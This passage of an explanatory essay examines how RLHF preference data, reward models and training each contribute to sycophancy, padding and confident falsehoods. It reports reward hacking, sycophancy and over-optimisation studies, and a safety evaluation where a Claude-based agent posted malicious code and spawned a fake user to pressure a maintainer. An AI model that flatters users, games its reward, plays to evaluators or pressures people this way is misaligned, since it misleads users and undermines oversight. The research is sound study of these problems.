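# Human Raters, Training and the Quality of Preference Data: Where RLHF Goes Wrong and Who Is Responsible

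## How human preferences become training data

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model on people's judgements of its answers. Paid raters read two or more responses to the same prompt and record which one is better. Developers fit a second model to those records so that it can score any response, and then train the language model to write responses that score highly. They use this method because most people can pick the better of two answers, even though nobody knows how to write a formula for a good one. Paul Christiano and colleagues popularised RLHF in 2017. *Open Problems and Fundamental Limitations of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Casper, Davies and colleagues, 2023) reports that by 2023 it had become the main way of finishing a large language model before release, with examples including OpenAI's GPT-4, Anthropic's Claude and Meta's Llama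 2-Chat.

The resulting models are known to flatter users, pad replies and sound sure of things that are false. Critics trace these faults to different stages of the same process. Some point to the raters, others to the training, and others to the companies that organise the rating.

### One prompt from start to finish

Suppose someone types, "I've had a cold for three days. Which antibiotic will clear it up fastest?" This person is mistaken, because viruses cause colds and antibiotics act on bacteria.

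The developer, the company that trains the model, first writes guidelines for the raters. Lambert's *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online textbook on RLHF, describes these as intricate documents full of corner cases and priorities. The developer might rank accuracy above friendliness, or might never mention users who hold false beliefs. OpenAI published its guidelines for InstructGPT, a 2022 forerunner of ChatGPT, and a few other companies' guidelines have leaked, but outsiders normally never see such documents, according to *Lecture 8*, Lambert's 2026 lecture on preference data.

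Many developers then buy the labour from a labelling vendor, a company that recruits, pays and supervises raters. A small contract costs around $500,000 and might run for six weeks, with weekly deliveries. Developer and vendor spend the first weeks narrowing down what they want, and the developer expects to discard a larger share of these early batches than of later ones. By the fourth or fifth week, the labels should be visibly improving the model. This does not always happen, and Lambert thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on labels that were never used to train a final model.

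Next, the policy (the language model being trained) generates the responses. Developers prefer to collect labels on text from the current model or a closely related one, because model families write differently and labels on another family's text are less useful. In the cold example, suppose response A explains that antibiotics will not help, suggests rest and fluids, and lists the symptoms that would justify seeing a doctor. Response B congratulates the user on acting early and compares amoxicillin with azithromycin in a neat table.

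A rater reads both responses and marks on a scale which is better. Some scales have five points with a tie in the middle. Anthropic's early work used eight points and so allowed no tie. Developers usually reduce the mark to a single preference label, with one response "chosen" and the other "rejected", which discards the strength of the preference. The label also doesn't show whether the chosen response was good, since one response is still chosen when both are wrong.

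### From choices to scores

The reward model takes a prompt and a response and returns a number, r. To fit it, developers use a formula for paired comparisons that Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B))

The sigmoid function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)), turns any number into a probability. Here x is the gap between the two scores, r(A) − r(B). If r(A) is 2 and r(B) is 1, the gap is 1 and the probability is 0.73, which means that 73 raters in 100 are predicted to choose A. Scores of 12 and 11 give the same prediction because only the gap matters. A gap of 0 predicts an even split, and a gap of 3 predicts that 95 in 100 will choose A.

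Fitting the reward model applies the formula in reverse, inferring scores from choices. For each label, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice. If A scores 1 point higher than B, the loss is 0.31 for a label favoring A and 1.31 for a label favoring B. Training adjusts the model to reduce the total loss, and with enough labels on one pair, the gap between the scores would settle where the predicted split matches the real one. Real datasets seldom have many labels on one pair, so the model has to generalize from other prompts, and it can do so incorrectly.

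Comparisons also lose information that raters cannot restore by trying harder. Casper and colleagues give an example with two kinds of behaviour. Raters always value the first at 1. They value the second at 10 in 40% of cases, but overlook its value in the other 60% and count it as 0. The first wins most comparisons, although the second is worth more on average.

Once the reward model exists, the raters' part is over for that round. The policy answers a large number of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring kinds of answer more probable. The objective, as Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, sets it out, has two parts: raise the expected reward, and pay a penalty for moving away from the base policy, the model as it stood before this stage began. A coefficient fixes how much drift a given gain in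 reward can buy. (In the ideal case the result is simple: training multiplies each response's old probability by a factor that grows exponentially with its reward.)

The penalty matters because the reward model is reliable only on text similar to what raters judged. Casper and colleagues note that without the penalty, language models often end up writing nonsense that scores well. Developers also collect new labels as the policy changes; Meta collected its preference data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Optimisation pressure is how strongly the process pushes the policy towards high scores, whether through long training, a weak penalty or picking the best of many samples.

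If the reward model ends up scoring B above A, the effect may extend beyond questions about colds. The policy may learn something as narrow as "compare antibiotics when asked" or as broad as "accept the user's premise and be warm about it", and a single label is consistent with both.

### Error, bias and taste

A rater might choose B by accident because they are tired, misread a line or click the wrong side. This kind of random error differs from rater to rater and tends to cancel out. Suppose every rater knows that A is better, but one in five picks B by mistake. Then 80% of labels favour A, the best-fitting reward gap is about 1.4 in A's favour, and the reward model still ranks the two correctly. If the developer pays five raters and takes the majority, the chance of a wrong label falls from 20% to about 6%.

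If the raters are perfectly careful but 60% of them believe that antibiotics cure colds, the gap settles at about 0.4 in favour of B. Collecting ten times as many labels would only estimate that wrong number more precisely. Taking the majority vote of five raters would make the errors more frequent, since the majority is wrong 68% of the time and a single rater 60%. More data is the usual remedy for noise, but it doesn't correct a shared bias, which is an error that most raters make in the same direction.

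The percentages here are invented, but the mechanism is real. Casper and colleagues say that common misconceptions can damage labels, and that the task itself can lead raters to make the same mistakes. For example, raters who have to pick text that satisfies certain constraints may come to favour evasive answers with little content. Lambert adds prefix bias, where the opening words of a response decide the choice, and preferences for length, certain formatting and agreement with the user. Length and formatting biases are comparatively easy to detect and correct in training. Sycophancy, which means endorsing a user's belief even when it is wrong, is harder, partly because developers often don't think to include it in the labelling criteria.

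Other choices involve no error. In the 2026 lecture, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, one by Claude 3.7 Sonnet and one by GPT-4o, and asks which is better. If an audience splits evenly, nobody in it has made a mistake. In the cold example, one person wants two sentences and another wants the whole explanation, and both would be right to reject response B.

The Bradley-Terry formula treats disagreements alike, whatever their cause. A 60–40 split over taste and a 60–40 split over a medical fact both produce a gap of 0.4 between the two responses' scores. Three early RLHF projects reported that raters agreed with one another, or with the researchers, between 63% and 77% of the time. Casper and colleagues object that the standard method models the remaining disagreement as noise. When raters split over taste, the score reflects only the majority's taste.

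### What human labels still do in 2026

Human raters no longer supply most of the feedback that shapes a new model. Where a program can check an answer, such as a sum or code that must pass tests, developers use the check as the reward and need no rater. Lambert writes that they turn to preferences when "there is no right answer".

Even there, a language model often does the rater's job. This is called AI feedback, and Lambert says in *Lecture 7*, another of the 2026 lectures, that it became the default after some early doubt. Price is an obvious reason, since a human preference label costs from $1 to $10 or more and a label from a model such as GPT-4o costs less than a cent. Anthropic's constitutional AI, from 2022, was the earliest documented large-scale use of AI feedback. In this method, a model compares responses using written principles. Rubrics are a more specific form of AI feedback.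 Each rubric lists criteria for one prompt, and a model marks each response against them. A rubric for the cold example might begin with "states that antibiotics do not treat colds".

Human labels are still used, though how much they contribute is unclear. In early studies, researchers claimed that AI feedback could replace them entirely, especially for chat. In later studies with broader tests that included reasoning, the best results came from sending the hard cases to people and most of the rest to a model. Frontier companies still guard their human preference data as a competitive advantage. Lambert takes that as a sign of its value but allows that part of the advantage may come from elsewhere, such as the companies' stock of real prompts. Outsiders do not know the mix of human and AI feedback used to train any leading model, so the evidence that human labels still matter at the frontier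 is mostly what companies pay for and protect. Companies also pay for evaluation. Arena, which runs public side-by-side comparisons of models, reached annualised revenue of about $100 million within some eight months of starting to sell such tests to businesses.

Lambert repeats a rule of thumb from the early arguments over AI feedback, that human data is "high-noise, low-bias" and synthetic data is the reverse. This cannot be literally true, since Lambert's own chapter lists human biases. If it were, little would remain of the case against raters, because collecting more labels can reduce noise. The rule is more plausible as a comparison. A thousand raters differ from one another in ways that a thousand calls to one model do not, and model judges have faults of their own, such as a preference for text they generated themselves.

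AI feedback still depends on people. Casper and colleagues observe that the judging model was trained on human-made data and that people write its instructions. A developer that replaces its raters with a rubric moves the judgement from many people who compare answers to a few who write criteria, and any criterion the writers leave out will be missing from every label.

### Where the faults could enter

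Casper and colleagues sort the problems of RLHF by stage, and much later discussion fits their categories. In the human feedback stage, raters hurry, hold mistaken beliefs, or face answers too hard for them to check. The reward model can be wrong even when every label is correct, because many different scoring rules fit the same labels. If the accurate answers in a dataset are also the longer ones, a rule that counts words will look almost as good as one that tracks accuracy. The policy can behave badly in new situations even if every reward during training was right, and it keeps habits from the text it learned on before any rater saw its answers. The survey also separates problems that better practice within RLHF could address, such as careless mistakes, from fundamental ones that it could not, such as the fact that people can be misled.

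The map has no region for the people who design the task. Their decisions do appear on it, but under human feedback, as though they were facts about raters. The survey mentions there that developers often pay by the example, which rewards haste, and that OpenAI selected raters partly for their agreement with its own researchers. One of its cases concerns a robotic hand that was meant to grasp an object. The raters saw only flat images, and the hand learned to move into their line of sight, where it appeared to be reaching the object. The survey files this under the limits of human evaluators, yet no rater chose the camera angle. (The authors do return to the companies near the end, where they ask them to disclose how they select and train raters and how they check the labels.)

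In 2023, Casper and colleagues found no public research on how the wording of instructions affects labels. There is now some evidence on how the format of the question affects them. Dsouza and Kovatchev (2025), in *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning*, had 33 graduate students label 720 items from an Anthropic dataset twice, once by scoring each response from 1 to 5 and once by choosing between two. Two students labelled each item, and they agreed about equally in both formats (0.48 and 0.43, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect). But the items on which they strongly disagreed were mostly different in the two formats, with an overlap of about a quarter. The preference implied by a student's scores matched that student's direct choice only 60% of the time, or 88% if "no preference" counts as compatible with either answer.

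Each item had only two raters, so chance must account for some of the shifting, and the instructions deliberately left "quality" undefined, which a commercial developer would not do. Even so, the labels changed while the raters and responses stayed the same, and a designer chooses the format.

Suppose the finished model is asked the question about the cold and recommends amoxicillin. One critic blames the rater, who preferred B when the guidelines called for A. Another thinks the labels were mostly sound and blames the reward model for scoring B's warm tone and tidy table too highly. A third thinks the reward model favored such answers only slightly, but hard training against it made the finished model give them regularly. The last critic blames the people who paid raters by the item and wrote guidelines that didn't mention false premises, because the rater did roughly what the job rewarded.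 The bad answer would look the same in all four cases, so telling them apart takes experiments that change one stage and hold the others fixed.

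## The case that the raters are the main source

The serious case against the raters assumes that they read every line and mark what they believe. Even then, people who judge text make predictable errors, and a reward model that learns their judgements well learns those errors too. A policy trained to score highly will then produce the kinds of text that trigger them. The argument does not depend on carelessness, which is mostly random and which developers can average out.

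Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) gave a short version of this argument in *AGI Ruin*, a 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to kill everyone. Yudkowsky writes that raters' errors are "regular, compactly describable, predictable", which means a reward model can learn them. Suppose raters in the cold example reward a warm opening whether or not the medicine is right. A reward model that tracked only medical accuracy would repeatedly mispredict those raters, and each misprediction would add to its loss. Training therefore favours a model of what pleases these raters, and the problem gets worse as the reward model predicts them more accurately.

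Yudkowsky concludes that an AI which perfectly maximised the scores people give would kill them. A reader can reject that conclusion and still accept the argument as an account of flattery and false confidence, which require only ordinary training on ordinary rating errors.

Paul Christiano disputes much of the list in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* but accepts this mechanism and adds a harder variant. Even if the labels contained no errors, a model that already had a good picture of how people judge could use it to predict the labels, and would then copy human mistakes on questions outside the training data. The two draw different conclusions from this. Christiano agrees that there is probably no reward we would want an arbitrarily smart AI to maximise as hard as it can, but he is most hopeful about rewards that get smarter as the model does. He also thinks that in almost every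 field it is much easier to check work than to produce it. If so, predictable errors limit what unaided raters can do, but better-equipped raters could do much more.

### How strongly raters favour agreement

*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) has the best-known evidence that raters share a bias towards agreement. The researchers had GPT-4 mark 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful, more polite or closer to the user's beliefs. A regression that predicted the rater's choice from those marks got 71.3% of unseen choices right, about as many as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

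Matching the user's beliefs and preferences was consistently among the strongest predictors of which response the raters chose, although an authoritative tone was a stronger predictor in some versions of the analysis. The raters also rewarded truthfulness. No feature shifted the chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points, so a response that agreed with the user and was otherwise equal would win at most about 56 comparisons in 100. That corresponds to a reward gap of roughly 0.24 in the Bradley-Terry formula.

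Agreeing with the user is often correct, and a regression that relies on GPT-4 to judge what is true can only partly control for this. Sharma and colleagues therefore ran a second test with 266 misconceptions, such as the belief that the sun looks yellow from space. Crowdworkers saw a user state the misconception and chose between a reply that corrected the user with an explanation and a persuasive reply that agreed, selected as the highest-scoring of 4,096 attempts. Five people without internet access judged each pair. They usually chose the correction, but less often as the misconceptions got harder. For the hardest group, the first version of *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* reports that the average worker chose the false reply more than 35% of the time.

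The implications of that figure depend on how the mistakes were spread. If every hard misconception split the workers 65–35, a majority vote of five would be wrong about 24% of the time and a vote of 51 only about 1%. If a third of the misconceptions fooled nearly everyone, extra votes would not help with those. Some of the error was probably random and some shared. Combining the five votes improved the results, but the researchers doubted that non-expert feedback alone could eliminate the problem.

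The ratings and models in that study are now old. In October 2026, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, returned to the same Anthropic data and added two newer datasets. One contains votes by users of Chatbot Arena, a public comparison site, and the other, Community Alignment, contains choices by annotators in five countries. They used a language model to grade how strongly each response endorsed the user's claim and whether the claim deserved that endorsement. The model's grades matched human grades on about 92% of test items.

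| Dataset | Chosen response more agreeable | Chosen response less agreeable | Gap, all claims | Gap, valid factual claims | Gap, invalid moral or interpersonal claims |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 35.5% | 24.9% | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Chatbot Arena | 28.4% | 19.8% | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| Community Alignment | 15.8% | 14.3% | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

Excluding the remaining comparisons, where the two responses were equally agreeable, the more agreeable response won about 59% of the time in the first two datasets and 52% in the third. The preference for agreement is real but about as modest as it looked in 2023, and much of it is justified. In the Anthropic data, the gap is four times as large when the user is right about a fact as when the user is wrong about a moral or interpersonal matter.

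Chatbot Arena shows the reverse pattern, and its +23.4 is the strongest figure here for the case against raters. Community Alignment weakens that case because its annotators slightly penalised agreement with the same kind of invalid claim. Bhattacharjee and colleagues suggest that the setting matters, since an Arena voter may pick whatever they personally like, while a Community Alignment annotator works in a setting that draws attention to values. The prompts and responses also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of setting, but it is still evidence against treating the bias as a fixed feature of human judgement.

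People may be more susceptible to flattery when it is aimed at them, and the crowdworkers in the misconceptions test were judging replies to somebody else. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) reports two preregistered experiments with 1,604 people, including one in which participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a model. The sycophantic responses left people less willing to repair the conflict and more convinced that they were right. Participants still rated those responses higher in quality and trusted the sycophantic model more. They were users rather than paid raters, so the finding applies most directly to developers who train on their users' votes.

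### Confident wording

Raters can also make mistakes when a response doesn't flatter them. In *Human Feedback is not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2023) had five models write summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides, with hidden instructions to sound cautious in some cases and authoritative in others. Crowdworkers marked the factual errors, and the researchers carefully checked 300 of the responses themselves.

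| Style of response | Responses with a factual error, according to crowdworkers | According to the researchers |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 7.1% | 12.5% |
| No instruction | 4.3% | 20.3% |
| Authoritative | 2.2% | 24.6% |

The crowdworkers reported the fewest errors in the authoritative responses, which actually contained the most. The researchers' sample had only about 60 responses per style, so the rise from 12.5% to 24.6% could be partly chance. The researchers also knew what they were testing. But a gap as wide as 2.2% against 24.6% is hard to explain by chance or by what the researchers knew.

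These workers were paying attention. In a companion experiment, Hosking and colleagues included responses that answered a different prompt, and workers rated them below the other response in the pair more than 97% of the time. Workers also marked these responses as less factual, although answering the wrong prompt does not make a statement false. The researchers suspect that people form a general impression and then find errors to match it. In the main experiment, a separate group scored overall quality, and their scores rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68).

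More recent studies support the same conclusion. *Plausibility as Failure* (2025) found that evaluators recognised fewer errors as chatbots' answers became more plausible and fluent. In *Label Over Logic?* (2026), labels naming an argument's source swayed people's judgements of fallacies more than they swayed language models'. *compar:IA* (2026), which describes a French government site where the public votes on chatbot answers, attributes many such biases to ordinary human judgement rather than labelling mistakes. It concludes that they are hard to remove while votes are being collected.

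### Why agreement between raters is no defence

Raters can agree with one another because they share a mistake, so a developer cannot establish that its labels are sound just by showing that its raters agree.

A developer that chooses raters by how often they agree can end up with the less accurate group. In one imagined group answering the earlier question about antibiotics, everyone knows that antibiotics do not cure colds, but each rater clicks the wrong response 20% of the time. Two of them will agree on 68% of comparisons (0.8² + 0.2²), and the majority will usually be right. In a second group, nobody misclicks, but 90% believe that antibiotics cure colds. Two of those raters will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²), and the majority will nearly always be wrong.

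The early RLHF projects that reported agreement of 63% to 77% could have had either kind of group. In Hosking and colleagues' first experiment, chance-corrected agreement on factual errors was 0.64, which they call good. In their second, with workers recruited in much the same way, the crowd still missed most of the errors that the researchers found. Low agreement does not rule out a shared bias either. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) found in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that even raters' inconsistencies leaned in particular directions. Detecting a shared bias requires a standard from outside the group, such as an established fact or an expert's check, and questions of taste may have no such standard.

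### From biased raters to the main source

To conclude from raters' bias that they are the main source of a model's faults, one must also assume that the rest of the process passes their bias along and adds little of its own.

An experiment by Sharma and colleagues comes close to testing this by changing how answers are scored while holding the answers fixed. They instructed a model to be sycophantic, sampled 4,096 replies to each misconception and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. For the hardest misconceptions, about 75% of the replies they kept were still sycophantic, compared with about 25% for a hypothetical scorer that always ranks truthful replies higher. Faulty scoring therefore accounts for around 50 percentage points in this rather artificial set-up.

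That is a large share, but the scores depend on both the raters and the reward model, and this experiment cannot separate their effects. Other results from the same study suggest that the labels are only part of the explanation. On the hardest misconceptions, the reward model preferred the sycophantic reply to the full correction 45% of the time, somewhat more often than the crowdworkers seem to have done (though different people had supplied its training labels). It also picked out more truthful replies when the researchers began the conversation with a request for truthful answers. Its training labels had not changed, so the model must have been able to recognise the truth better than its ordinary scores showed.

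Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) compared people and models more directly in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They rewrote responses to exaggerate one feature at a time: length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness. For each feature, three people, four reward models and three language models acting as judges evaluated each of 100 pairs. The models' choices went against the human majority in 39.4% of cases. On average, more of a feature made people slightly less likely to choose a response (a correlation of −0.12) and a strong reward model more likely to choose it (+0.36).

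Reward models chose the flattering response about as often as people did, which fits the idea that models reproduce raters' bias unchanged. But for jargon and vagueness, they contradicted the human majority more than half the time. In the training labels, when only one of two responses used jargon, raters had preferred it 54.4% of the time, so a slight lean in the labels seems to have become a strong one in the model. The people in the experiment were not the people who labelled the training data, so some of the gap between models and people may come from differences between these two groups.

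Some sycophancy arises without raters. Sharma and colleagues found it in Claude 2 before reinforcement learning began, and they think the earlier stages of training probably contributed. Bhattacharjee and colleagues trained a small model on scores from an AI judge whose rubric rewarded a value such as supportiveness or social harmony. The model agreed inappropriately about 3 percentage points more often than models trained with rubrics that rewarded the opposite. In a separate test of 14 finished models, placing a short profile of the user just before the question raised inappropriate agreement by 7 points on average.

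Sycophancy could even come from correct labels. If most users in a dataset are right, raters will rightly reward agreement. Bhattacharjee and colleagues point out that a model may learn from this that agreement is rewarded in general. It could then agree with users who are wrong.

A lean of only 56 to 44 in the raters' labels could still be the main cause of a model's regular flattery if everything after labeling only magnified it. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows mathematically how training can enlarge a bias that begins in the labels.

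It is also unclear how much of the measured error comes from the raters and how much from their working conditions. Hosking and colleagues told their workers to look facts up on Wikipedia or Google and paid them 60 pence to check two responses for seven kinds of error. Median pay was more than £13 an hour, so a typical worker spent less than three minutes on each pair. The workers in the misconceptions test could not look anything up. When Christiano says that checking is easier than producing, he makes a comparison with research and development, where a checker normally has time and tools.

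The rater explanation is most convincing for confident falsehoods. If raters miss an error, the reward model can't learn from their labels to penalise it, and may even learn to reward the tone that hid it. The explanation is least convincing for jargon and vagueness, which the reward models favoured far more than people did.

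## The case that the training process is the main source

The strongest argument against the training process is that the finished model can turn out badly even if the raters make no mistakes. Suppose that in every comparison about colds, they choose the response that tells the user antibiotics will not help. The reward model may still learn the wrong lesson from these correct labels. For example, it may score longer responses higher because the accurate ones were also longer. This does little harm on the responses the raters saw, where length and accuracy went together. But training then moves the policy towards whatever scores highly, including very long responses that are no more accurate. No rater approved those responses, because they did not exist when the raters did their work.

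### Over-optimisation with perfect labels

This argument is hard to test with real raters, because their mistakes are mixed with the reward model's. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, replaced the raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model from OpenAI's InstructGPT project, which they called the "gold" reward model. A policy wrote pairs of responses, and the gold model labelled 100,000 pairs, always marking the response it scored higher as better. The researchers treated the gold scores as the truth, so these labels were never wrong. They then trained smaller "proxy" reward models on 90,000 of the labels and optimised the policy for high proxy scores.

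They applied the pressure through reinforcement learning and through best-of-n sampling, in which the policy generates n responses to a prompt and the proxy selects the one it scores highest. With both methods, the proxy score kept rising, while the gold score rose for a while, levelled off and then fell.

To describe the curve, Gao and colleagues measured how far the policy had moved from the base policy, using a standard measure of the difference between two probability distributions called the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For best-of-n it is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Writing d for its square root, they found that the gain in gold score followed

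best-of-n: R(d) = d(α − βd)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d(α − β ln d)

Roughly, α sets how fast real quality improves at first, and β sets how fast the improvement wears out. With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, the gain from best-of-n peaks at 1.25 when the distance d is 2.5, which means picking the best of about 1,400 responses. Picking the best of 22,000 lowers the gain to 1.20. The gain from best-of-n disappears at twice its peak distance, and the gain from reinforcement learning disappears at about 2.7 times its own peak distance. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula from runs with n up to 1,000, and it still held when they checked it up to 60,000.

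Random error in the proxy cannot easily explain the fall in true quality. Gao and colleagues consider a case where the proxy score equals the true score plus independent noise. If the noise varies as much as the true score does, the true score rises by half a point for every point gained on the proxy. For the kinds of noise they study, true quality never goes down. A fall requires systematic error in the proxy, and they attribute most of the fall to responses unlike any in the proxy's training data. For example, in other InstructGPT experiments, they had seen trained policies write very long answers where people would have preferred short ones.

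More labels and larger reward models both helped. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance, but above that number every proxy improved with more labels. Making four passes over the same labels had no effect, while making one pass over four times as many labels improved the result substantially. As the proxies grew from 3 million to 3 billion parameters, β shrank steadily, so real quality rose higher before it fell.

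The usual penalty for drifting from the base policy helped less. In these runs, it worked like early stopping, changing where on the curve training ended without raising the curve, although the researchers warn that this result may depend on their settings. Pausing to train a new reward model on fresh labels should raise the curve. By their formula, and under some simplifying assumptions, splitting training into k rounds this way adds βd ln k to the final gold score.

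No human rater took part in the experiment, yet quality still fell. The gold model had originally been trained on human labels, but the experiment treated its scores as the truth, so its quirks cannot explain why the policy's gold score dropped. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that labels can also differ from what people want, and that their experiment does not capture this gap, so it leaves out the raters' share of the blame. It shows that training can lower quality even when the labels are perfect, but not how much of a commercial model's flattery arises this way.

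Later work has kept the basic picture and added the effect of data, which the 2022 formulas did not describe cleanly. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias, 2026) used a gold model with 70 billion parameters and up to 300,000 comparisons. It found that the achievable gain grows roughly as the square root of whichever is smaller, the KL divergence or the logarithm of the number of comparisons. A developer with few labels therefore gains nothing by optimizing harder, and adding labels helps slowly, since going from a thousand comparisons to a million raises the maximum achievable gain by only about 41%.

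Aouad and colleagues also tried noisy labels, 33.6% of which contradicted the gold scores. The best achievable gain still grew with the data in much the same way, as one would expect if random error mostly averages out, though the formula fitted a little less tightly. They cite researchers who found the same rise and fall when training the policy directly on preference labels, without a separate reward model, and others who reduced the fall by combining several reward models. Their own experiments again used a gold model in place of people, and they leave a test with human preferences to future work.

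### Stronger models under the same pressure

Gao and colleagues thought their models were too weak to manipulate the proxy actively, and cautioned that the curves might break down once models could. In November 2026, Paul Christiano, who recently joined the OpenAI Foundation's board, warned that much stronger systems are learning to do something similar. *'Sock puppets'* (Field, 2026) reports that Christiano and Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, called RLHF a temporary band-aid at that month's Hinton Lectures in Toronto. They argued that it rewards a model for getting a high score rather than teaching it to help people.

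According to Wells (2026), in *Driverless*, Christiano puts the risk of an AI takeover within three years at "something like a coin flip" if development continues as fast as possible. One of his examples came from a safety evaluation by the UK's AI Security Institute. An agent built on Anthropic's Claude posted malicious code on GitHub to complete a challenge, then created a second agent that posed as a user and pressed the human maintainer to accept the code. Christiano also said that models already adjust their behaviour to what they think an evaluator is looking for, according to Gibbs (2026), in *Expert warns AI could create confusion to undermine governments*.

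If Christiano is right, hiring better raters will help only for a limited time. Patel (2026), in *Paul Christiano*, summarises Christiano's view that better graders and fixes for reward hacking (scoring well without doing the intended work) will help for the next few generations of models. The argument also applies beyond RLHF, since reward hacking can happen just as well when a program, rather than a rater, assigns the score.

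The forecast goes well beyond what the over-optimisation experiments showed. Gao and colleagues compared policies with 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters and found, to their surprise, that the larger one exploited the proxy no more than the smaller. Both were tiny by today's standards, so this is weak evidence about current models. The GitHub episode is more recent, but it does not show which stage of training produced the behaviour.

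### Reward models compared with people

To show that training adds its own bias, researchers can compare a reward model's preferences with people's on the same responses. In the experiment by Bharadwaj and colleagues, GPT-4o rewrote both versions of each response, one to exaggerate a feature and the other to take it out again, so the feature was the main difference between them.

People chose the longer version 33.7% of the time, while the reward models scored it higher 60.1% of the time. For jargon, the figures were 20.9% and 47.5%. People's preferences alone cannot account for these gaps of about 26 percentage points. The reward models favoured length but were nearly neutral on jargon, which people disliked. Training a policy on such scores would therefore encourage padding and do little to discourage jargon.

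The training explanation fits lists and flattery less well, because the reward models favoured both about as often as people did. Language models acting as judges chose flattering responses about 75–85% of the time, against roughly 50% for people, so a developer that replaces raters with AI feedback could make its flattery problem worse.

In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models against correct answers instead of human choices. They gave each model maths questions with a short correct answer, an incorrect answer of similar length and a correct answer padded to nearly three times the length. The oldest model did no better than chance when the answers were of similar length, but usually picked the correct answer when it was padded. Several newer models sometimes made the opposite mistake, preferring a short wrong answer to a long correct one.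 Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and seem to have overcorrected. A bias that reverses when developers curate the data differently is hard to explain as a fixed human taste.

All five models also penalised answers that expressed doubt. Adding "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" to the correct answer reduced their accuracy by an average of 22.6%. This bias could easily have come from raters, since the crowdworkers who missed errors in authoritative text would have taught a reward model to favour confident answers. Without human choices on the same items, Fein and colleagues cannot tell how much the models added to the raters' bias.

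Their results on sycophancy are more useful here because three of the reward models went through the same training pipeline but had different underlying language models. The researchers kept only questions that a reward model got right when the user expressed no opinion, and then had the user suggest a wrong answer.

| Reward model | Preferred the user's wrong answer |
|---|---|
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 (8 billion parameters) | 24% |
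| Skywork, built on Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 31% |
| Skywork, built on Qwen3 (0.6 billion) | 43% |
| Allen Institute, built on Llama 3.1 (8 billion) | 58% |
| OpenAssistant, built on DeBERTa (older) | 63% |

Each model was tested on a slightly different set of questions, so small gaps mean little. But the rate for one of the two Skywork models built on Qwen3 is nearly double the rate for the other, which suggests that the same pipeline can produce quite different amounts of sycophancy depending on the model it starts from.

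Fein and colleagues removed much of the bias about length and doubt by deleting a single direction from the reward model's internal representation. The same method failed on sycophancy because whenever it reduced agreement with users who were wrong, it also reduced agreement with users who were right or had some other drawback.

### Sycophancy from harmless-looking comparisons

The clearest recent example of reasonable labels producing a bad result comes from OLMo 3, an open model whose training data anyone can inspect. Its developers used direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the policy on pairs of chosen and rejected responses without a separate reward model. In *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization*, Blank, Ying and colleagues (2026) measured how often the 7-billion-parameter version abandoned a correct answer when the user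 objected. The rate rose from 12% before DPO to 32% after it.

A search found no examples that could have taught the model to give in to users who were wrong. Only 4% of the conversations had more than one turn. In 11 of them the user corrected a fact, and the model never gave in when the user was wrong.

The cause was how the developers made the pairs. For about half of them, a large model (Qwen3-32B) wrote every chosen response and a tiny one (Qwen3-0.6B) wrote every rejected response. This is a sensible shortcut because the large model usually writes better answers, but it also gives in to users 22.5 times as often. DPO raises the probability of chosen text relative to rejected text, so the policy learned to resemble the large model and differ from the small one in every respect, including some that the pairs never displayed. When Blank and colleagues trained on these pairs alone, the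 rate of giving in reached 35%, and when they swapped the labels, making the small model's responses the chosen ones, it fell to 0.6%.

In 15 more training runs with other pairs of models, the ratio of the two models' sycophancy predicted the trained model's sycophancy fairly well (R² = 0.76). Deleting up to 60,000 suspicious pairs from the dataset had only a weak effect, apparently because the signal was spread thinly across all of the data.

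People rated none of these pairs, so the study rules out raters as the cause only in this setting, and the large model may have learned its sycophancy from human preferences earlier. The effect also depends on the training recipe. The other main part of the OLMo 3 data, in which GPT-4.1 judged responses from a pool of 23 models, increased sycophancy less than half as much. In Tülu 3, an earlier open model, DPO on judged pairs slightly reduced sycophancy.

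### Sycophancy before preference training

If a model is already sycophantic when preference training begins, the sycophancy did not start with the raters or the reward model. Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that large pretrained models, which had only learned to predict text, already tended to agree with a user's stated opinion, and that RLHF neither increased nor reduced this tendency. Later checks conflicted. One found the same tendency in Google's PaLM models and found that it increased with model size. Another reran part of the 2022 test on OpenAI's base models and found little or none.

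In *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026) argue that these studies measured two different behaviours. They gave multiple-choice questions to 13 versions of open models from five families, covering each available stage of training. In one test, a claim such as "I think the answer is B" came before the question. In the other, the user objected after the model answered.

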